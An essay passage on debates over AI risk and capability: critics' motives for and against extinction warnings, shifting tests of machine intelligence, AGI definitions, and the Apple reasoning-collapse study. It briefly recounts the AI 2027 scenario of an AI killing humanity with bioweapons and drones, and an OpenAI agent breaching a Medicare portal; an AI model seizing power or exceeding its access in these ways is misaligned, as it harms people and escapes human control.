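Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He headed his first section with Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", and opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. An AI releases biological weapons in the major cities, killing almost everyone, and has drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker added that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

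Quoting a forecast's most lurid details is fair when the forecasters chose them, but Pinker's treatment of the dates is less fair. He conceded that Alexander had given no date for extinction, but then said that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the year the forecasters had thought most likely. He did mention that their median dates were somewhat later. Still, readers could easily conclude that the forecasters expected the massacre within months, although the passage he had just quoted puts it in mid-2030.

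*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, describes both men as thinking AI dangerous and wanting regulation. Neither wants a ban now, although Alexander would accept a permanent one on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fell short. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Whether people will do so looks like a *crux*, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. Both men could look for evidence in how much authority companies and governments already give to AI systems.

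Robbins also reports harsher language from Pinker, who called concern about machines' suffering "depraved", a judgement on the people who feel it. He dismissed Alexander's odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points", which contains a real criticism, although it sounds like another diagnosis. Lewis's remedy for Bulverism was to check the other man's sums. If a forecaster gives a probability without any sums, there is nothing to check, and the probability is only worth as much as the forecaster's judgement.

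### Panic, religion and fumes

Other critics that autumn explained the fear of AI by the psychology of the people who felt it. Lind (2026) called it a panic in the title of his article, *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*. People can panic about real dangers, so calling their fear a panic doesn't show that it is unfounded.

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim preposterous and said Coxon had been "huffing the fumes" at his former employers, though Hamiel also undertook to address what Coxon had said. The factory idea can be tested, because if working at an AI company produces the fear, researchers who have never worked at one should be much less afraid. But a critic who also dismisses those researchers as uninformed has ruled out every possible witness, since the factory idea already discounts people who have worked at AI companies.

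The comparison with religion is also common. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) appeared under a summary that blames AI companies' "fixation on a coming machine god" for making matters worse. The article responds to an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal, which Korman considers a mundane security failure and the real kind of danger from AI. Anyone can investigate whether a company neglected ordinary security because its staff were thinking about superintelligence, and the answer would not depend on whether their hopes and fears resemble a religion.

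Several critics disputed the warnings of extinction without diagnosing the people who made them. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. He complains that people who warn of extinction count all future human life as exposed but describe the hazard only as "AI", a term too vague to reason with. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one, so an expert's figure implies expertise that nobody has. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also objects to numbers without data, but she misreports Hubinger's 10% estimate as applying by 2030 rather than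 over the next decade, which makes his claim much bolder than it was.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers had more sympathy for people who feared extinction by AI than for the fear itself. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that climate change had always been his "anxiety of choice", but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about extinction by AI. When a colleague, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, he agreed. He then decided to examine for himself how worried he ought to be, rather than ask why Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, would give up mathematical research out of fear.

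### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Accusations about money are more serious than accusations about mood, because money often does affect what people say. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball, the science writer who also assessed the newer cold fusion work, sees the story of AI destroying humanity as one the AI industry imposes. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports a similar view from the technology critic Paris Marx, who calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype the companies' products and play down ordinary harms. Wennerberg himself assumes the researchers are sincere.

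*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), published on 15 October between Alexander's two exchanges with Pinker, distinguishes three versions of the charge. The first is that the companies are advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone would surely be capable of office work. The second is that they are distracting people from present harms. The third is that they want regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit a few large firms and shut out their competitors. Alexander calls all three clearly false and offers evidence against them.

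Some people who worry about AI's dangers have no product to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

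Alexander also shows that the fear is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. A document dated 27 October 2013 records Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussing the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Amodei did not work in technology then. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about how to get competing AI organisations to cooperate on safety.

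This is strong evidence against the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell a product, because the belief came years before the product. It is weaker evidence about why his company publicises the danger now, since a company may mention a sincere belief more often when doing so is good for business. Benthall points out both that the concern was among the founders' original motives and that the latest warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. People can assess the risk of regulatory capture by reading a proposed rule and working out which firms could afford to comply. A rule that entrenched the largest companies would do so even if its author sincerely feared extinction.

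The essay has other weak points. Alexander says that independent experts are "just as concerned" as those at the companies, but he gives no figures for company staff, so the survey shows that outsiders are worried but not whether they are as worried as insiders. He names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award with Yann LeCun, as independent voices and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to warn about AI, as Alexander himself mentions. Alexander also remarks in brackets that LeCun, the one of the three who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. This is the kind of argument from motive that the essay sets out to refute. If running an AI company can explain both Amodei's alarm and LeCun's calm, it could explain any opinion they held, so it isn't evidence for or against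 either view.

People who defend the warnings also accuse the other side of acting for money. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes how many accounts on X suddenly began calling Coxon and others part of a paid influence campaign. He argues that industry insiders and political groups amplified these accusations because they want AI left unregulated. He grants that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI too, and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion.

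### When a motive is evidence

In the invoice example, Ana's interest in the company mattered only when Ben had to take her word for something. Likewise, Pinker's claim that machines lack a drive to dominate, and the reply about resources, would be just as strong if they were anonymous. But Hubinger's interests matter when judging his 10% estimate, because it rests partly on what he has seen inside a company and partly on his judgement, and outsiders can inspect neither.

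Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, handles Coxon's case well in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He rejects the claim that humanity may be gone within five years, but he defends Coxon against people who had lied about how long he worked at Anthropic or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Coxon spent about three years at the two companies, so he can testify to what people there think, but Marcus does not accept that this makes Coxon an authority on extinction.

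How much an insider's motive matters also depends on how well the insider can judge the question. Suppose a reader gives the danger a 5% chance of being real before hearing an insider's warning. In one case insiders judge poorly, and 60% of them come to believe in the danger if it is real and 40% if it is not, perhaps because the companies hire people who are already worried. In another case they judge well, and the figures are 90% and 10%. In both cases, everyone who believes in the danger warns of it. The accusation of marketing is that many insiders who don't believe in the danger, here half of them, also warn of it.

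| | Reader's estimate if only believers warn | Reader's estimate if half the unconvinced also warn |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders judge poorly | 7% | 6% |
| Insiders judge well | 32% | 8% |

If Gold is right that nobody has the relevant expertise, the top row applies, and settling the dispute over sincerity should change the reader's estimate by less than two percentage points, even if Alexander proved that every warning is heartfelt or Marx proved that half are advertising. If insiders do know something, sincerity matters a great deal, and it becomes worth asking who gave up shares to speak. Both the accusers and the defenders have been arguing about sincerity without first settling whether anyone has the relevant expertise.

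Funding also matters because one campaign can produce many posts that appear independent. Suppose each post that mocks the danger is very weak evidence for safety, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If a hundred people reached that view independently, their posts would together multiply the odds of safety by nearly 14,000. If one campaign wrote all hundred, they would together multiply the odds by only 1.1. Johnston's charge therefore affects how much weight the number of posts deserves, as does the same charge when critics make it against groups that pay to spread warnings. It has no bearing on any argument a post contains, because a reader can check the argument without knowing who paid for it.

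## From chess to the Riemann hypothesis: changing the test for machine intelligence

Alexander listed blunders that Pinker had cited and that later models no longer made. His list echoes an old complaint that sceptics pick a new test for machine intelligence whenever a machine passes the last one. Some sceptics do this, but if an enthusiast declares in 1958 that chess requires intelligence and a philosopher denies it in 1998, nobody has changed their test, because the philosopher never accepted chess as one.

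### Turing's list and the AI effect

Turing's 1950 paper lists things that people said no machine would ever do, such as have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, use words properly or do something really new. Turing wrote that people usually gave no reasons for these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each built for a narrow purpose.

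He also noticed that explaining how a machine might do one of these things did little good, because people felt that the method, which had to be mechanical, was "really rather base". Later writers named this reaction the *AI effect*: once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck found it throughout the field's history. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter summarized it with a definition that no machine can ever meet, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

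People can object to a machine's method before it succeeds, however. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not by chance. He set this condition before any machine had written a passable sonnet, so someone who shares his view can dismiss a chatbot's sonnets today without changing the test. But Jefferson did not explain how anyone could check whether a machine had met his condition.

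### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess, and few people thought that IBM had reached the core of human intellect.

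Hofstadter openly changed his mind about whether chess requires general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

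He added that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess the way an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. A year later the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, writing that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap. The two men agreed about what the machine did but disagreed about whether the word "think" applied to it, and another match could not have settled this.

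The next test after chess was Go, which has far too many positions for Deep Blue's kind of search. The journalist George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* in 1997 that a computer's victory over a human champion at Go would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Lee said he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative. But the psychologist Erik Santoro recalls that conversations about AlphaGo would "gravitate to what the AI couldn't yet do".

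Some critics had never treated games as a test of machine intelligence. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" covers unrelated systems, each built for a specific task such as chess, Go or translation, and that grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. This argument fits Deep Blue and AlphaGo, neither of which could play the other's game, but it fits language models much less well, since people use the same model to translate, write programs and prove theorems.

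### Passing the Turing test

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from human after five minutes of questions. He also expected that by then people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing's first prediction came true about 25 years late. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was which. Participants mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character and 36% of the time when it wasn't, which still meets Turing's threshold. The second prediction failed, because people immediately disputed the idea that machines think.

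Many of them had been doing so for decades. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could give perfect answers in Chinese without understanding a word. Marcus, who played down the 2025 result, had already written in 2014 that the test rewards evasion, after a weak chatbot fooled a third of the judges at a London event. He proposed testing instead whether a program could watch any television show and answer questions about it.

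Jones and Bergen's own figures also show that the test measures something other than intelligence. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed for human 23% of the time, while GPT-4o, a far more capable system, passed 21% of the time.

### The Olympiad and the proofs of 2026

In 2019 a group of researchers including the mathematician Kevin Buzzard challenged others to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They called it one of AI's "ultimate grand challenges". Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, which experienced forecasters had thought very unlikely, as the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*.

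Enthusiasts who said the challenge had been met were relaxing its terms. The 2019 rules required proofs that a computer could check and a program released to the public beforehand. These systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and had not been released. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, warned that scores depend heavily on test conditions and that the companies had chosen their own.

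Other people reasonably said that contest problems, which have known solutions and take a few hours, reveal little about the ability to do research. This implied a further test. Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician working with DeepMind, told Reuters that mathematicians might be less than a year from using AI on unsolved research problems. Ten months later, in May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years.

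Two of the Millennium Problems came next. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each in 2000. In his official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, Charles Fefferman wrote that standard methods seemed inadequate and that "we probably need some deep, new ideas". OpenAI's September proof showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Fefferman's statement explicitly allows such a force, so discounting the proof because of it would have meant changing the test. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a stronger result.

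On the same day, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

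The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from.

Similar arguments predate that definition, although it looks like a case of moved goalposts and the article's own introduction calls it radical and new. Silvia De Toffoli argued in a 2021 paper that proof is more than deduction from axioms and has to suit human agents. Mathematicians had the same argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Before the Riemann result, Tao had also asked his colleagues to care less about who proves something first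 and more about digesting proofs. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him alongside Buzzard, who said of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

So the definition has a respectable history, but it doesn't affect the question of ability. A mathematician and an AI system established whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, which no human being or machine could do a month earlier. Calling the result something other than a proof doesn't change that. The definition also commits De Toffoli and Duede to dropping their objection to this proof if an AI system turns the 17 million lines into an argument that mathematicians can follow and learn from.

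Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had set a different test in interviews in 2025. He said AI systems could not yet invent a good conjecture, as opposed to proving somebody else's. A sceptic who now asks for an AI that could come up with the Riemann hypothesis is using a standard that a leading promoter of AI proposed well before the proof.

People who fear AI also have to show that they set their tests when they say they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as writing that people had named an AI proof of the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Dated quotations would support this claim, but Yudkowsky's post includes none. And by conservation of expected evidence, if the proof should alarm us, each year in which AI failed to find one should have slightly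 reassured us.

### Santoro and Monin's experiments

The reactions to AlphaGo led Santoro and Benoît Monin, both then at Stanford, to test whether news of AI makes people redefine what is human. They listed ten attributes they considered shared with AI, such as using logic, language and memory, and ten they considered distinctively human, including humour, morality and love, which also appear in some form on Turing's list. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, by a small margin on the shared attributes and a large one on the others.

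In the main experiment, around 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable properties of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* that the people who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Further experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants in all, gave the same result, even when the researchers only mentioned that AI was improving. Santoro and Monin note in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they collected the data before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

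Neither account reports the effect size. With 400 people in each group, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, so the shift could have been small.

Santoro and Monin called their finding the "AI Effect", but it differs from the older idea of that name, which is that people stop valuing whatever machines can do. The researchers predicted that readers of the AI article would likewise rate logic and language as less essential to being human, but they did not. Nor did anyone in the experiments abandon a test they had agreed to, since the researchers compared different people and asked about being human rather than about intelligence. The result makes it plausible that some people look for new distinctions when they feel threatened, but using it against a particular critic would be psychologizing.

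People don't always respond to AI by raising the standard for humanity. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, participants came to see real people as less human when AI agents seemed to have social and emotional abilities. When the agents had abilities incompatible with being human, participants saw people as more human by comparison.

### How artificial general intelligence arrived

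Promoters have had more freedom to change their test, because they also wrote the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 the company described it as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition, a system able to produce about $100 billion in profits. A lot of money depended on the wording, because a declaration of AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

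OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

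The charter's definition was vague but testable. Researchers could sample occupations in proportion to the wages they pay and compare Astra, working alone, with people who do those jobs. OpenAI built part of such a test in 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations. No comparable test could show whether a spiritual concept has arrived. Brockman made both the bold claim and the modest one in the same briefing, and Horne (2026) points out in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI. This is a motte-and-bailey, although Brockman deserves some credit for admitting that the term is "fuzzy".

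Three days later, *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reported that an OpenAI executive considered AGI 80% complete and expected an internal system by the end of 2026. If two people at OpenAI held these views, neither moved the goalposts, but a company whose staff disagree about whether they have already achieved AGI has no working definition of it.

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced the arrival of AGI in March 2026, citing the popularity of a program called OpenClaw, and again in September, citing Astra. On a call with investors in August, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. An intelligence that is general only for certain tasks is hard to tell from ordinary software. TechSpot's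 headline attributes his enthusiasm to his sales, but the two announcements would be just as inconsistent whatever his motive.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) warn in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that claims about a goal as underspecified as AGI cannot be refuted, and that developers favour definitions of intelligence convenient for benchmarks or for selling products. They recommend that researchers replace the goal with several specific ones.

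### Predictions that outlive their dates

A date makes a prediction easier to refute, unless the speaker later moves the date. In 2020 Elon Musk told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human "next year" or within two years. In January 2026, at Davos, he thought it might come by the end of that year and would come no later than 2027. Anyone who keeps predicting something within two years will eventually be right if it ever happens, so being right in the end is weak evidence of good judgement.

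One of Amodei's predictions was precise enough to check. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The six-month deadline passed in September. In October he acknowledged that some people thought he had been wrong, but said the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with.

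In March he had said "the code", without naming particular companies. In early 2026 Google's parent company told investors that AI agents were writing about half of its code. If one of the keenest users of AI had reached only half by then, the software industry as a whole is very unlikely to have reached 90% the previous September. So the prediction failed as he first worded it. The narrower version may well have been true, but he used it to defend the original when he could have said that he had been right only about his own company.

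Dan Williams, who is himself sceptical of imminent superintelligence, thinks the enthusiasts have been right about the direction of AI and that the best arguments against them concern only speed and scale. That is a fair verdict on Amodei too, but a dated prediction is a claim about speed, so it can be wrong even if the direction is right.

### When a new test is honest

The best defence of changing a test is that a machine passed the old one in a way that showed it was a poor proxy. People who proposed chess wanted to detect general intelligence and assumed that nothing else could win. Suppose that in 1979 somebody gave a generally intelligent program a 90% chance of beating the champion and a specialised one only 5%. A win would then have a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a specialised program could win by search. If that raises the second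 figure to 90%, the ratio falls to 1, and the critic has good reason to look for another test.

This defence needs evidence about the test beyond the fact that a machine passed it, since that fact alone doesn't show that the test can be passed without intelligence. Deep Blue's known method and ELIZA's score were both such evidence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention another kind, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data, which anyone can check by writing new questions.

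An honest critic who discards a test also stops counting failures on it. If chess has a likelihood ratio of 1, winning and losing are equally uninformative, so someone who dismissed Deep Blue's win can't cite a chatbot's illegal chess moves as a sign of stupidity. Weak tests still provide some evidence, and it accumulates. Five independent passes with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 each would multiply by more than seven the odds that machines will eventually match people at the remaining tasks, so a critic can't dismiss them one at a time.

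Promoters can change their test on the same terms. OpenAI could say that "most economically valuable work" was a bad measure of AGI, explain why and propose a better one. It would then have to stop describing Astra as the AGI its charter promised, at least until someone had run the new test.

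## Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" and the charge of mere pattern matching

Many people who deny that language models reason say that the models only match patterns from their training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested models' reasoning on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. It reported that the leading models tested solved the small versions but failed completely at larger ones. Critics of AI took this as proof of their view, while defenders blamed the test, and each side was partly right.

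### Four puzzles and a collapse

The study focused on *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out a long series of steps before they answer. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model with and without these steps, and OpenAI's o3-mini.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times. A program checked every move, and a solution failed if it contained a single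 illegal one.

On the smallest puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves), but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle did not help.

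Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also conceded that their puzzles covered only a narrow range of reasoning tasks, which is a good reason to doubt such a broad conclusion.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and code

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging point is that Apple's River Crossing test included puzzles that have no solution. Mathematicians had already shown that six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat for three people, yet the models were given a score of zero on these puzzles.

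Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space, because a model can write only a limited number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in one answer. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so a full solution for up to 12 disks fits within Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens. That is a good objection to any result above 12 disks, but eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens.

Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and proposed that the models had chosen to stop. He quoted one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If this added assumption is right, a model that can solve the puzzle should make correct moves until it stops, but on the eight-disk tower the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50.

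Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm success rate. This is weak evidence about whether the models reason, because the puzzle is a textbook programming exercise, and a model that had memorised the program would pass as easily as one that understood the puzzle.

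In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues disclosed that they had dropped the towers above 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They explained that larger crossings need a bigger boat, which changes the puzzle, but did not plainly concede that the dropped crossings were impossible. They were right that their main finding did not depend on the dropped puzzles, since most of the models they tested already failed the crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

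They rejected the programming test because they wanted to know what models can do unaided, as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand. That is a reasonable question. But they also asked how a model that cannot reliably follow steps could be expected to write complex code. This amounts to a prediction that it could not, which has failed, since AI systems now write large programs, including the computer-checked proofs of 2026.

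In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues in Madrid (2025) tested two of Lawsen's objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the model to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output length cannot explain the whole collapse. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

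For River Crossing, the Madrid group used only solvable puzzles, and the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, and repeating this 98 times before a last crossing brings everyone over in 197 trips. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. Size alone was a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

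### Failed reasoning or accumulated slips?

A sudden collapse looks like a sign that a model never understood the puzzle. But suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, whatever the size of the tower:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 1 in 29,000 |

The model is equally good at every size, but its score collapses because the number of moves doubles with each disk. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of such errors, the randomness in how a model picks its next token. When they removed this randomness, a DeepSeek model collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Random choice was therefore not to blame, but a model can also make small errors in the calculation before the choice.

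Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute the collapse to errors of this kind. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. If it always gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens, the errors add up over a long task until one of them produces a wrong token. Because these errors are related to each other, simple multiplication as in the table fits the data badly. Raju and Netrapalli derived a formula with two adjustable numbers, one for the noise and one for how many ways the model can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such ways, the formula reduces to

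accuracy = 1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>

where c is the length of the task and r the noise rate. With r at 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

They tested three models from 2025 on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be wrong, and supplied a rule for working out which disk to move from the move number. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, following the predicted curve.

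The formula failed completely for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suggested that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. This would have been an ad hoc rescue if they had not tested it, but they made the model use a single method, and the formula then fitted.

These critics conclude that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning. Apple's researchers could accept every measurement and still disagree, because they count carrying out steps reliably as part of reasoning. The disagreement is about what "reasoning" means, so testing models on more puzzles will not settle it.

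### How models did in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. The stronger models kept working at higher difficulty levels. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Only OpenAI's kept solving logic problems perfectly up to the sixth level, while most models failed from the third. But no model solved the fifth level of the puzzle of measuring water with two jugs.

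The study's interpretation is weaker than its data. It assumes that a model that truly reasons should decline gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. Yet the study gives the formula used in the table above, in which a steady rate of small errors produces an abrupt collapse. It also counts an answer as a "collapse" if the model doesn't finish within its budget, which mixes failures of reasoning with the output limits Lawsen complained about.

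Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a better test, because it uses problems that no model can have seen. The researchers randomly generate a hidden formula with many terms, each involving three of 12 variables. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 worked examples, and must name the three variables in the next term. To do so, it has to cancel the effect of every earlier term from the examples. A blind guess is right once in 220 tries. They tested two frontier models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to write and run code:

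| Earlier terms | Sol alone | Sol with code | Opus alone | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

In a further experiment with two smaller models, the researchers left a successful program in the conversation but no longer let the models run code. Accuracy on the next term was 0.4% or less, about what guessing would give. Even with a working program, the models needed a computer to carry out the steps.

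Apple's central observation therefore still holds. Without tools, models become unreliable at long sequences of exact steps, even when given a written method, though newer models get further before failing. The river-crossing puzzles that had no solution show nothing about the models' abilities, and the "fundamental barriers" now look like limits on executing steps without tools. A model that writes a correct program for a formula generated that day has worked out what needs to be done, even if it could not carry out every step itself.

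### Parrots and leaked answers

The charge of pattern matching is older than reasoning models. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. Others say that a model "only predicts the next word", which fairly describes what it produces at each step but does not explain how it arrives at the prediction. Predicting the next line of a correct proof may require working out what follows from the lines before.

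One way to test whether a model is merely matching patterns is to examine its internals. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which they had never shown it. A model that merely strung moves together would not need such a representation.

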